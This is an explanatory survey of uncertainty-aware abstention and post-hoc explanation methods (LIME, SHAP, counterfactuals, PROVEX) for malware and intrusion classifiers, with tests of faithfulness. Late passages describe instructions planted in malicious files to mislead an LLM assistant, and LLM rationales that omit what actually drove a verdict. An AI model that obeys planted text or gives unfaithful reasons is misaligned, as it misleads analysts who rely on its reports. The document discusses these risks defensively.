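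A Bayesian model weighs many possible versions of the classifier by how well they fit the data. Kolicic, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Inherently Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware Models for Online Learning in Cyber-Security Problems*, use Gaussian processes, a Bayesian method whose uncertainty grows where training examples are scarce. Because the computation grows with the cube of the number of examples, they retrain on recent data plus a random sample of older data. *Quantifiable Uncertainty* (2026) notes that ensembles and Bayesian neural networks are better calibrated but need a great deal of computation to run on raw program files.

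To choose which files people should label, *CITADEL* (2025) combines three signals that take less compute: closeness to the model's decision boundary, distance from the training data, and low confidence. Choosing only files near the boundary can miss those unlike anything in the training data.

### What abstention costs

When a model abstains, its error rate on the remaining cases falls partly because the difficult ones are no longer counted, but someone still has to judge them. In the 2017 test, if analysts had judged all 2,627 rejected apps correctly, the error rate for all 9,000 apps would have been 5.6%. If they had misjudged a fifth of those rejected apps, it would have been 11.5%, still far below the original 32%.

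Labelling the apps takes considerable work, though. Barbero and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day, so the 2,627 apps would take 33 days. Their system rejected about 26 apps a day, well within that capacity. But their collection contained only about 14 malicious apps a day, so at least roughly half of the rejected apps must have been harmless.

The mail system handles far more files, so a threshold of 0.05 applied to every attachment would reject about 5,000 ordinary harmless files a day, on top of the 1,094 alerts the team already has. This would happen even without drift, because the guarantee allows a 5% rejection rate. A threshold of 0.001 would cut those rejections to about 100 a day but would let more unfamiliar files through. Applying the threshold only to alerts would add no cases to the queue, but it would miss malicious files that the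 classifier had passed as harmless.

During calibration, teams can either limit the rejection rate or set a minimum F1 for the cases they keep. In their main test, Barbero and colleagues capped rejections at 15% during calibration and maximised F1 on the kept cases. In another test, they required an F1 of at least 0.8 during calibration and minimised rejections. The rejection rate then stayed below 10%, but F1 on the kept cases fell as drift increased.

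*DRMD* (2025) trains a malware detector by trial and reward, with rejecting a file as one of its possible actions. The designers set a penalty for rejection that applies during training. The detector can reject files as they arrive, whereas the earlier methods did so at the end of each month. The tests allowed competing methods the same number of rejections. This matters because almost any method can become more accurate on the files it keeps by rejecting more files.

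Analysts can recover some of the effort they spend on rejected cases by using them as training data. Jordaney and colleagues retrained their classifier with the correctly labelled rejected apps and tested it on another 9,000. The retrained classifier missed 255 malicious apps and raised 87 false alarms. The original had missed 2,890 on the earlier batch but raised only 2 false alarms.

### Where the guarantee fails

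Conformal evaluation guarantees a limit on how often the system rejects cases that resemble the calibration set. It can't guarantee that the system will reject cases unlike that set, which is what an analyst worried about a new kind of attack needs.

Drift also breaks the guarantee that no more than about 5% of harmless invoices will fall below a threshold of 0.05. If suppliers change their billing software, far more may do so. Barbero and colleagues accept that conformal prediction, the theory behind the method, is unsuitable for adversarial settings such as malware, because new cases are not exchangeable with old ones. They use low p-values as a warning that exchangeability has failed, and recommend treating a rising rejection rate as a sign that the model needs retraining.

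The same tests also covered CP-Reject, an earlier method that relies on the guarantee directly to limit the number of errors. On the Android apps, its F1 was similar for kept cases, rejected cases and all cases, so the rejections achieved almost nothing. It worked much better on the PDFs, where there was little drift.

Deliberate evasion is harder to detect than ordinary drift. Attackers have a reason to make malicious files resemble harmless ones. When they succeed, the classifier calls the file benign, and a comparison with known harmless files shows nothing unusual. No strangeness measure can separate two files whose features are identical. A high p-value is therefore weak evidence that a file is safe, especially when someone may have designed it to look ordinary. An attacker might also send many odd but harmless files to fill the analysts' queue.

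Engineers can update the calibration set with recent cases, but they need reliable labels for them. A new malware family may spread for weeks before such labels exist, and many cases at a border desk may never be labeled.

The guarantee is also an average over all cases, which could matter a lot at a border. Suppose a threshold of 0.05 sends 5% of ordinary travellers to an officer. If 2% of these travellers have unusual travel histories, the system could send 60% of that group and just under 4% of everyone else, and still meet the 5% limit. Calibrating separately for the group would fix this only if the agency had enough reliable labels for people in it.

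## How an explanation of one decision is produced

After the system accepts the classifier's verdict on the invoice, the analyst may want to know what that verdict depended on. Some models are interpretable, meaning they are simple enough for a person to follow their calculations. For other models, engineers need a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model's decision. These methods are designed to answer different questions, so two correct explanations of the same alert can differ considerably.

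A toy classifier illustrates the differences. It flags a file that contains a script (A) and either calls the network (B) or lacks a publisher's signature (C). It outputs 1 if A and (B or C) holds, and 0 otherwise. The file whose classification is to be explained has all three properties, so the output is 1.

### Imitating the model near one case

One option is to find a simple model that behaves like the real one for similar cases. Researchers call this a local surrogate. The best-known method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built as follows:

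1. Describe the case as a list of facts that a person can understand, each present or absent. These may differ from the model's own features.
2. Make many variants of the case by removing facts at random.
3. Run each variant through the model and record the output.
4. Give variants closer to the original more weight.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, using at most K facts, and report its coefficients.

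Formally, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²)

Here f(z) is the model's output for variant z, g(z) is the surrogate's output, and D is the distance between the variant and the original. The width σ sets how quickly the weight π falls with distance, and the penalty Ω rules out surrogates with more than K facts.

The toy file has only eight variants, so LIME can use all of them. If σ is set so that the weight halves with each removed fact, the fitted surrogate is:

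g = −0.30 + 0.89A + 0.22B + 0.22C

The script has the largest coefficient, which is reasonable. But the surrogate gives a file with only a script 0.59, while the toy classifier gives it 0. A linear model adds up each fact's separate contribution, so it can't express that one fact counts only when at least one of two others is present. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist when the model is highly non-linear even near the case being explained.

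A real file has too many variants to try them all, so LIME samples some. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that this sampling makes the explanation itself uncertain. The computation is fast, at least for forests of trees. Ribeiro and colleagues explained one decision by a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 variants. At that speed, explaining the mail system's 1,094 daily alerts would take less than an hour.

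An explanation can reveal flaws in a classifier that scores well on test data. In the LIME paper, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right 94% of the time on held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either topic. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

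Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, designed a surrogate for security models because two of LIME's assumptions often fail there. The model may bend sharply near the case, and the features may depend on each other, as bytes in program code do. LEMNA also queries the model on variants, but it fits a mixture of several linear models and takes the explanation from the one that fits best near the case. It also limits the differences between the coefficients of adjacent features, which add up to:

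Σ |βⱼ − βⱼ₋₁|

Here βⱼ is the coefficient of feature j. This is a fused lasso, which makes neighbouring bytes enter the explanation as a group.

Guo and colleagues tested LEMNA on a classifier for malicious PDFs and on a model that finds where functions begin in program code, and they report that it imitated both more accurately than earlier methods did. *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics* (Bhusal, Shin and colleagues, 2023) cites later tests suggesting that LEMNA may do worse than LIME and SHAP on security tasks. LEMNA's grouping of adjacent features makes sense for a sequence of bytes but much less for a list of keyword counts, where neighbours may be unrelated.

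### Dividing the score among the features

An analyst may instead want to know how much each feature contributed to the score. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, measure this with SHAP. The method uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this case and a baseline.

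Imagine revealing the features to the model one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in output when it appears, and its share is the average credit over all possible orders. For feature i out of M features:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't contain i. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known.

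The baseline for the toy file is a file with none of the three properties. The properties can be added to the baseline in six orders. In four of them, the script comes after the network call, the missing signature or both, and adding it changes the output from 0 to 1. In the other two, the script comes first and changes nothing, and the property added second changes the output instead. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for the script and 1/6 each for the network call and the missing signature.

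These shares depend on the baseline. SHAP normally averages over a collection of background files rather than using an empty one. Suppose every background file contains a script, half call the network and half are unsigned, independently of each other. The average output is then 3/4. The script's share falls to zero because every background file also has one, and the other two features get 1/8 each. If suppliers all used billing software that adds scripts, an analyst who compared the invoice with other invoices would get different shares from one who compared it with files in general, and both would be correct.

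Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of shares, only Shapley values have three properties together. The shares add up to the difference between the output and the baseline, absent features get a share of zero, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present. The proof assumes that a way of handling missing features has already been chosen, so engineers can't use it to decide which background to use.

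With 696 features, the formula would need about 10²⁰⁹ sets. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact computation is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every model. Lundberg and Lee's approximation, Kernel SHAP, uses the same kind of regression as LIME with different weights. For the toy file, it gives equal weight to the six variants with one or two properties and forces the surrogate to match the full file and the empty one exactly. The coefficients are then 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 instead of LIME's 0.89, 0.22 and 0.22. A later version, Tree SHAP, is designed for models made of trees, like the one that scored the invoice.

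SHAP could divide the invoice's raw score of 4.6, the total from the trees, among the file's features. With a baseline of 0, the script might account for 2.1, the randomness of the bytes for 1.4 and everything else for 1.1. These shares explain the raw score but not the 9% chance that the file is malicious, because the base-rate correction doesn't come from any feature of the file.

Both LIME and the usual SHAP approximations can also query the model on impossible inputs. If a PDF can only call the network through a script, no real file has a network call without a script, but the calculation still includes the toy classifier's output for such a file.

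### Finding the smallest change that reverses the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar case that the model would have classed differently. Bhusal and colleagues define it as the closest case with the opposite prediction. Written as a search, it is:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here x is the actual case, x′ is the altered one, and d measures the size of the change. For the toy file, d is the number of properties removed. Removing only the network call isn't enough, because the file is still unsigned. Signing the file, which removes the "unsigned" property, isn't enough either, because the file still calls the network. Removing the script makes the output 0, so this is the smallest counterfactual.

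For a real file, engineers have to decide how to compare different kinds of changes and which changes to allow. At a border desk, a counterfactual in which the traveller is ten years younger would show that age affected the score, but the traveller couldn't act on it. One in which the traveller bought the ticket earlier might be more useful, but it might also help a smuggler. Nadeem and colleagues warn that some security research gives users explanations that are also exposed to adversaries. Counterfactuals are especially risky because they describe how to get past the model.

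The toy counterfactual also doesn't show that the file would be safe without its script. It describes only what the classifier would do.

### Finding facts that guarantee the decision

A sufficient reason is a set of facts about the case that guarantees the output whatever the other features are. A set S qualifies if

f(z) = f(x) for every case z that agrees with x on S

and if no smaller set inside S also has this property. The set is smallest in the sense that nothing can be dropped from it, although a different sufficient reason may contain fewer facts.

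A program can find a sufficient reason by starting with all the facts and trying to drop each in turn, keeping a fact only if the output is no longer guaranteed without it. For the toy file, dropping the missing signature leaves the script and the network call, which still guarantee an alert. Dropping either of those would remove the guarantee, so the two together are a sufficient reason. If the program drops the network call first, it finds a different sufficient reason, the script and the missing signature, so displaying only one reason leaves out the other.

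The Shapley values, the sufficient reasons and the counterfactual all correctly describe the toy classifier, but none of them gives its whole rule. A second toy classifier makes this clearer. It flags any file that contains a script, and any file that both calls the network and is unsigned. It flags the same file as before, and the baseline is again an empty file.

| Account of the flagged file | Flags if A and (B or C) | Flags if A, or both B and C |
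|---|---|---|
| Shapley values for A, B, C | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Sufficient reasons | A with B; A with C | A alone; B with C |
| Smallest counterfactual | Remove A | Remove A and B, or A and C |

The Shapley values are identical, so an analyst who saw only these values couldn't tell whether the script was needed for the alert or enough to cause it. The script is needed but not enough in the first classifier, and the reverse is true in the second. The sufficient reasons distinguish the two rules, but even the complete list for the first classifier doesn't show how that classifier treats an unsigned file that has no script and makes no network call.

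Guarantees are much harder to check with 696 features. For the classifier in the invoice example, a program could fix some of the features, find the leaf with the lowest value that the file could still reach in each of the 500 trees, and add up those values. If the sum is still above the alert threshold, the fixed features guarantee an alert. The resulting list of features may be too long to read, and it may be longer than necessary because a single file may not be able to reach all of those leaves at once.

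### Comparing the case with similar past cases

Analysts often remember a similar case, and a system can look one up for them. The example-based explanations listed in the review by Nadeem and colleagues include nearest neighbours, which are the past cases closest to the new one, and prototypes, which are cases chosen to represent a group.

A program could find neighbours for the invoice using the same distances as the strangeness measure described earlier, but these neighbours might be similar in ways that the classifier doesn't use. It could instead count how many of the 500 trees put two files in the same leaf, which is more informative about the model's decision. If the invoice shares a leaf with an older file in 480 trees, those trees gave both files exactly the same numbers.

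Past cases also come with labels, which the other methods don't use when they explain a decision. If investigators found eight of the ten nearest files harmless, that is some evidence about the invoice itself as well as about the model. The evidence is weaker if the labels are antivirus votes or the neighbours come from a balanced training collection. The program will return the ten nearest neighbours even if the file is unlike anything in the collection, so the display should include the distances.

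### Explaining an anomaly detector

Many network-defence systems learn only from normal activity. A common design is an autoencoder, which compresses each input and then tries to reconstruct it. Because it has learned to reconstruct normal traffic, it reconstructs unusual traffic poorly, and the system raises an alert if the error is above a threshold. The model has no "malicious" class, so an explanation has to show how the case differs from normal activity.

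*DeepAID* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) argues that explanation methods built for classifiers with labelled classes don't suit anomaly detectors. Its own method searches for a reference, an input that the detector would not flag as anomalous, and reports the most important differences between the reference and the anomaly.

Suppose an office computer sends 4 gigabytes to an outside server at three in the morning. The search might find that the same connection with 50 megabytes would look normal. The explanation would then give the volume as the difference. This wouldn't rule out the hour as a factor, because 2 gigabytes at noon might also have looked normal. Bhusal and colleagues class DeepAID as a counterfactual method, and like the toy counterfactual, it reports one way to reverse the decision when there may be several.

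Han and colleagues adapted the method to three kinds of data: tables of traffic statistics, sequences of log entries, and graphs of logins. For log entries, the detector predicts each entry from the earlier ones and treats an entry as an anomaly if it gave that entry a low probability. They also built an extension, Distiller, which stores the explanations and the analysts' feedback in a small state machine that analysts can read and edit.

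Explanations can be misleading when a system has several stages. In Alzubi and Stahl's system, 100 anomaly detectors trained only on normal data first flag network traffic. A random forest, trained partly on their results, then refines the decision, and LIME explains the random forest. The analyst therefore learns what influenced the second stage, but not why the detectors flagged the traffic. A display should name the stage that the explanation covers.

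### Explaining a graph of system events

Some detectors work on a provenance graph, which records what happened on a computer. The nodes are processes, files and network connections, and each edge is an event, such as a process reading a file. *PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) adds explanations to KAIROS, a detector of this kind. KAIROS predicts the type of each event from the events before it and uses its prediction error as the anomaly score. It adds up scores over 15-minute windows and raises an alert when suspicious windows form a chain.

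A web server starting a command shell may be suspicious even though each program is ordinary on its own, so a list of feature values wouldn't explain such an alert well. PROVEX therefore gives each edge in the graph an importance between 0 and 1. It applies a mask that can weaken or remove edges, and adjusts the mask until few edges remain but the model still behaves much as it did on the whole graph.

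PROVEX uses three explainers. GraphMask looks for the important edges in a whole window, and GNNExplainer looks at the surroundings of single events. The third, VA-TGExplainer, learns a range of possible masks instead of one. For the edge between nodes i and j, it samples:

mᵢⱼ = sigmoid(μᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ · σᵢⱼ)

The sigmoid function maps the result to the range from 0 to 1, ε is random noise, and training sets the centre μ and the spread σ. Dhanuka and Rastogi added this explainer because small changes in the starting point could make a single mask select different edges. They note that when either of two edges would be enough for an alert, an ordinary explainer might pick one arbitrarily.

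B and C are in this position in the toy classifier. If half the sampled masks kept A with B and the other half kept A with C, the average importance would be 1 for A and 0.5 for each of the others. B and C would then count as "moderate" contributors under PROVEX's rule of thumb, although the alert needs one of them. The variance would help here, because an edge that alternates between 0 and 1 has a variance of 0.25, while an edge that is always 0.5 has a variance of zero.

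PROVEX computes this uncertainty but doesn't show it to the analyst. Dhanuka and Rastogi leave displaying it to future work, although a sample output in their appendix has a field for it. Even if the analyst could see the variances, they would need to know which edges appear together to see that B and C are alternatives.

The system was tested on one known attack from a 2018 dataset recorded on a single computer. GraphMask ranked the web server's launch of a shell highest, and removing that edge from the graph cut the anomaly score by 78% and ended the alert. Producing an explanation can take tens of seconds per alert, and the explanations were not formally studied with security analysts.

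### Reasons written by a language model

Analysts increasingly read explanations written in ordinary sentences. Ndichu and colleagues place 20 of their 87 core studies in a category for generative AI, which covers uses such as summarising incidents and drafting response plans. A language model writes an explanation one small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on its instructions, the evidence it was given and the text so far. An analyst's ability to learn about a classifier from the explanation therefore depends largely on what the model was given.

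The assistant might receive another model's attributions, such as the SHAP shares for the invoice, and write that the script contributed most to the score. An analyst can check this sentence against the numbers. The attributions would not support an added claim that the script downloads malware, because they show only that the script raised the score. The text can also be wrong because the attributions were wrong. PROVEX already produces a readable summary of its edge scores, and Dhanuka and Rastogi imagine a dashboard that would describe an edge as a rare event that was critical to the alert.

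Often the assistant receives evidence about the file instead. *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Cisco study in which several language-model agents analysed a fairly simple piece of malware, and more preliminary work by Google in which language models follow a fixed workflow. Such agents can run other software and base their report on the results. For example, they can use a decompiler, which turns a compiled program back into something like source code.

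Such a report may be very useful, but like a test on an isolated machine, it describes the file, not what the classifier relied on. An assistant given only the alert record for the HCL Notes component could write a plausible paragraph about malicious program files, but it would be guessing what the classifier relied on.

The Cisco agents took 46 minutes for their one sample. Investigating all 1,094 daily alerts in the mail example at that rate would need about 35 such teams of agents running around the clock. Raff and colleagues think the 46 minutes could still be worthwhile compared with an expert's time, and they suggest sending simpler cases to AI and harder ones to people.

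A language model can also classify the alert itself and explain its own decision. Unlike when it puts another model's attributions into words, there may be no separate record of what influenced the verdict. If the model gives its verdict first, that verdict is part of the input when it writes the reasons, so it can produce a sensible justification even if those reasons had no effect. If it writes the reasons first, they can influence the verdict, but so can parts of the input that the reasons don't mention. Neither order guarantees that the stated reasons are faithful, meaning that they report what the verdict depended on.

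In network defence, the attacker may have written part of the evidence. A malicious invoice could contain a false comment that its script only checks the totals, or an instruction addressed to the assistant. Ndichu and colleagues recommend testing how well assistants resist such planted instructions and how often they make things up. An analyst can reduce the risk by asking the assistant to cite the log entry, line of code or attribution behind each claim, and then checking it herself.

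## How to test an explanation before using it

An explanation can look sensible and still be wrong about what the classifier relied on. If the analyst's screen lists the script as the main reason for the invoice's score, she can test that claim herself or ask whoever runs the model, either the vendor or in-house engineers, to test it.

| Check | Warning sign | Who can usually run it |
|---|---|---|
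| Remove the named features and score the case again | The score hardly moves | Maintainer, or an analyst who can edit and resubmit the file |
| Produce the explanation again | Different features come out on top | Either |
| Change the case slightly | The score stays the same but the explanation changes | Maintainer |
| Use a second method | The methods name different features or opposite directions | Maintainer |
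| Compare the named features with the case | The file lacks the feature, or the feature has nothing to do with security | Analyst |

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, ran several of these checks on four neural networks. Two detected Android malware, one detected malicious PDFs, and one looked for vulnerabilities in program code. They compared six attribution methods. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA only query the model, while the other three use its internal weights:

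- Gradients measure how fast the output changes with each feature.
- Integrated Gradients adds up these rates along a path from a baseline to the case.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output backwards through the network to the inputs.

In 2023, Bhusal and colleagues scored eight explanation methods on eight numerical measures. The tasks were detecting malicious PDFs, manipulated images and anomalies in system logs. They also interviewed one or two security experts about each task.

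### Remove the named features

In the most direct test of faithfulness, Warnecke and colleagues set the k features that the explanation ranked most relevant to zero, then recorded the model's score for the class it had originally predicted. If the explanation named the right features, the score should fall quickly as k grows. The table gives the area under the curve of score against k for two of the networks, so lower is better.

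| Method | Malicious PDFs | Android program code |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.206 | 0.499 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.213 | 0.504 |
| Gradients | 0.213 | 0.858 |
| LIME | 0.257 | 0.919 |
| LEMNA | 0.405 | 0.983 |
| SHAP | 0.565 | 0.966 |

On the Android code, only the top two methods found features whose removal made a real difference to the classifier.

For the invoice, SHAP attributed 2.1 of the total of 4.6 to the script. Suppose the maintainer removes the script and the total falls to 2.5. The raw score then drops to 0.92 and the corrected probability falls from 9% to about 1.2%, so the explanation passes. The maintainer should also remove a few features at random, because if the model reacts to any change, the explanation would pass too easily. An analyst can run a rougher test by removing the script from a copy of the file and resubmitting the copy. This also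 changes the file's size and the randomness of its bytes, so a change in the score may not be due to the script alone.

A failed removal test doesn't prove the explanation is wrong. In the second toy classifier, the script has a Shapley value of 2/3, yet removing it changes nothing, because the network call and the missing signature still trigger the alert. The maintainer would have to remove features in pairs to see the script's effect.

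Engineers can test many combinations of features at once by calculating a faithfulness correlation. Under the definition in *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025), they replace random subsets of features with a baseline value, then correlate the sum of each subset's attributions with the resulting change in the model's output. A value near 1 is good, while a negative value means that features with larger attributions tended to affect the output less.

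The faithfulness test, like LIME itself, may use impossible inputs, such as network traffic whose average packet is longer than its longest one. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, changed LIME so that the input variants it generated obeyed rules that exclude such inputs. They compared this version with ordinary LIME on four public traffic datasets and three types of model. The faithfulness correlation changed sign in 5 of the 12 comparisons. For the neural networks, LIME's average correlation fell from 0.28 to −0.07.

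El-Mahmoud and colleagues also prove that two models can agree on every valid input and still get different explanations if the method queries them on invalid variants. A method that uses only valid inputs must give both models the same explanation. The negative average doesn't show that the rule-abiding version is worse, because replacing features during the faithfulness test may itself have produced impossible traffic. They leave measuring this to future work.

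### Produce the explanation again

LIME, SHAP and LEMNA query the model with random variants of a file, so a second run on the same file can give a different list of features. Warnecke and colleagues ran each method three times and counted how many of the top ten features recurred. On the PDF detector, the average overlap was 45% for LIME, 41% for SHAP and 30% for LEMNA. On the Android code, where they compared the top 50 features, no query-based method exceeded 4%.

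Some of this instability probably comes from small samples. Warnecke and colleagues used 500 variants for LIME, while Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 in their timing test. An analyst who sees the list change can try more variants before giving up on the method.

Getting the same list of top features on every run is only weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. The three methods that use the network's weights do the same calculation every time, so they repeat perfectly whether or not they are faithful. LIME also repeats perfectly if its random numbers are fixed. In six of El-Mahmoud and colleagues' comparisons, ordinary LIME repeated its top features perfectly, but the version with valid variants had an average overlap of only 0.575. They changed both how LIME draws its variants and how it repairs them, so we can't tell which change mattered more.

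LIME and SHAP can also give empty explanations, because they need some variants that the model puts in the other class. In one of the Android datasets, only 31% of the harmless apps had at least 5% of their variants classed as malicious. Most of the rest got useless explanations, sometimes all zeros. Analysts should expect this more often when they ask why the classifier passed a file as harmless than when they ask about an alert.

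### Change the case slightly

If a tiny change to a case doesn't change the score, the explanation should usually stay the same too. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) describes a way to test this when detecting attacks on connected devices. The test starts with 50 benign and 50 attack cases and tries ten small changes to each. The changes affect only nine continuous traffic statistics, such as the rate, and are scaled to 1% of the interquartile range. For each case, the test keeps up to five altered versions that have the same predicted class and a similar confidence. It then compares the rankings, directions and sizes of the attributions.

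The restriction on confidence matters because an explanation should change when the model's output does. Even with the restriction, the explanation sometimes changes for a legitimate reason. For example, if the invoice is one byte below a size at which many trees split, adding two bytes may change which features the score depends on. The maintainer should therefore look at several altered files before blaming the explanation method.

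This check can contradict the previous one. Plain gradients give the same explanation each time they are run on the same input, but Bhusal and colleagues found them the most sensitive of the eight methods to slight changes in the input, with a score of 0.726 where lower is better. Integrated Gradients had the best score, 0.183, and LIME scored 0.249.

*Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) uses a looser standard of stability, under which attacks of the same class should get similar explanations. SHAP was less stable than VoTE-XAI, a logic-based method, and sometimes missed features that were critical to security. But if a classifier relies on different features for two attacks of the same class, a faithful method should explain them differently.

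### Compare two methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The interviewees cared about which features came out on top, in what order, and whether each pushed the prediction up or down. Nearly all of them said that the numbers themselves weren't comparable across methods. The simplest of the six measures that came out of these interviews is:

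feature agreement = number of features in both top-k lists / k

Suppose SHAP lists the script, the randomness of the bytes and the file's size, in that order, as raising the invoice's score. LIME lists the script as raising it, then the size as lowering it, then the title's length as raising it. The lists share two of their three features, so feature agreement is 2/3. Only the script has the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is 1/3. Sign agreement is also 1/3, because only the script has the same direction in both.

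The example closest to police work was a neural network that predicted whether COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, would label a defendant high or low risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods, the rankings of the features were negatively correlated for some defendants. Agreement on the top five features was somewhat better, but the data had only seven features, so any two lists of five must share at least three. For a network that sorted news articles, most pairs of methods agreed on the position of fewer than 10% of the top features.

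In tests, how closely explanation methods agree varies with the model and the data. On images, LIME and SHAP shared 95% of their top features. El-Mahmoud and colleagues found weaker agreement on network traffic, with average rank correlations between 0.26 and 0.31 over all pairs of explanations. Many of those pairs explained different models, but LIME and SHAP also disagreed when they explained a single neural network on one dataset, with a correlation of −0.14.

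Krishna and colleagues also showed data scientists conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do. It is better to write down what each method measures, because both lists may be correct answers to different questions. If the analyst needs to know whether the script mattered, the removal test is more useful than choosing between the lists.

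Agreement between explanation methods can also mislead. In El-Mahmoud and colleagues' tests, two methods had rank correlations above 0.9 on three of the four datasets. But both explained the same network and used the same rule to choose a reference case, so an analyst shouldn't count them as two independent confirmations.

### The impossibility theorem

An analyst who sees that byte randomness has a +2 share of a file's score may conclude that a slightly more random file would score higher. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can't guarantee that such conclusions are correct.

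Take a model with one feature, the randomness of the bytes on a scale from 0 to 8. The invoice is at 6 and the baseline file at 3. With a single feature, the SHAP share is simply the model's total for the invoice minus its total for the baseline file. Here are two possible models:

| Randomness | Total in model P | Total in model Q |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (baseline) | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 6 (invoice) | 3 | 3 |
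| 7 | 3.7 | 2 |

Both models give the invoice a share of 3 − 1 = 2, but making the file slightly more random raises the total in P and lowers it in Q. Anyone who sees only the share must give the same answer for both models, and so will be wrong about one of them.

The theorem extends this to any method with two properties. The first is completeness, which means that the shares add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. The second is linearity: if the model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the share it would get on its own. For any rule that reads the shares and answers "rising" or "falling":

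guaranteed success on rising models ≤ 1 − guaranteed success on falling models

A rule that is right at least 80% of the time for every falling model is right at most 20% of the time for some rising model. Tossing a coin is right 50% of the time for both kinds, and any rule that beats a coin toss for every model of one kind does worse than a coin toss for some model of the other.

The proof assumes, first, that the feature can vary around its current value and that the baseline includes cases outside that neighbourhood. Second, it assumes that the set of possible models can combine any behaviour near the case with straight-line segments elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size can. The 500 trees that scored the invoice produce steps rather than slopes, so they don't meet the second assumption exactly, but P and Q could easily be redrawn with steps.

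The theorem's guarantee covers the worst model in the set, so explanation methods might work better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on real tables and images. They report that SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing when used to tell which way to move a feature to raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to that feature. LIME and gradients, which the theorem does not cover, could do better on simple tables but not on images.

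*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It argues for attributions to whole groups of features. Group attributions may suit PDFs, where several features can record the same script.

The analyst may still use the shares to choose which features to test. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and then querying the model repeatedly. For the invoice, the maintainer could vary the randomness in small steps and record the score each time. The result would be a statement such as "without the script, this file would have scored 0.92", which doesn't depend on how SHAP divides credit. A share of 2.1 doesn't support that statement by itself, and the model may still use a feature whose share is zero.

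### Check the named features against the case

The analyst is usually better placed than the maintainer to run this check. If the explanation names a script and the PDF doesn't contain one, something went wrong in feature extraction, the explanation or the display. If the script is there, she can read it and see whether it only adds up the totals.

A feature that is present but seems irrelevant is harder to judge. The 5G study counts an explanation as correct if it matches how the attack is known to work. This is a good test of the model and the explanation together, but either could cause a mismatch. A security expert whom Bhusal and colleagues interviewed about PDFs would have discarded every explanation method that didn't rank the average position of images first. Choosing explanations this way tends to favor those that make the model look sensible.

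Warnecke and colleagues' detector of malicious PDFs had an accuracy of 99.4%. Its explanations were dominated by counts of JavaScript, which appeared in 88% of the malicious files and 6% of the harmless ones. JavaScript is a sensible clue, although an attacker could avoid or disguise it. But the explanations also included the number of US letter-sized boxes and the number of trailer sections (a routine part of a PDF's structure). Warnecke and colleagues concluded that these two features were artefacts, accidental patterns in the training collection that had little to do with security.

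The time zone of the creation date was another of the detector's leading features. Bhusal and colleagues trained a similar network on the same kind of data, and Occlusion, a method that replaces features and measures the change in output, ranked that time zone first. They rated Occlusion worst overall, partly because it missed the familiar signs of malware, even though its faithfulness score of 0.676 was far above SHAP's 0.171. Some of that high score is circular, since Occlusion works much like the faithfulness test. But Occlusion may also have correctly identified the features that a bad model relied on.

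The removal test can help distinguish the two possibilities. If the maintainer changes only the invoice's time zone and the score falls sharply, the explanation was faithful and the classifier has learned something it shouldn't use. The analyst should then give less weight to alerts that depend on the time zone, and the maintainer should fix the training data. If the score doesn't move, even when related features are changed too, the explanation is more likely to be wrong.

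Warnecke and colleagues found artefacts in all four systems they examined. The vulnerability finder, for example, gave weight to many semicolons, brackets and equals signs. It also cut each piece of code to 50 tokens (words or symbols), which sometimes removed the part an analyst would need to judge the code.

### Test written rationales separately

None of these results shows whether a language model's written reasons are faithful. Analysts who can edit what the assistant receives can test this by planting a possible influence. They can submit the invoice's alert record several times, then submit it several more times with an added line saying that a senior analyst considers such files harmless. Repetition matters because the answers can vary by chance. If the verdict regularly changes from "malicious" to "harmless" and the reasons never mention the senior analyst, they have left out something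 that affected the verdict.

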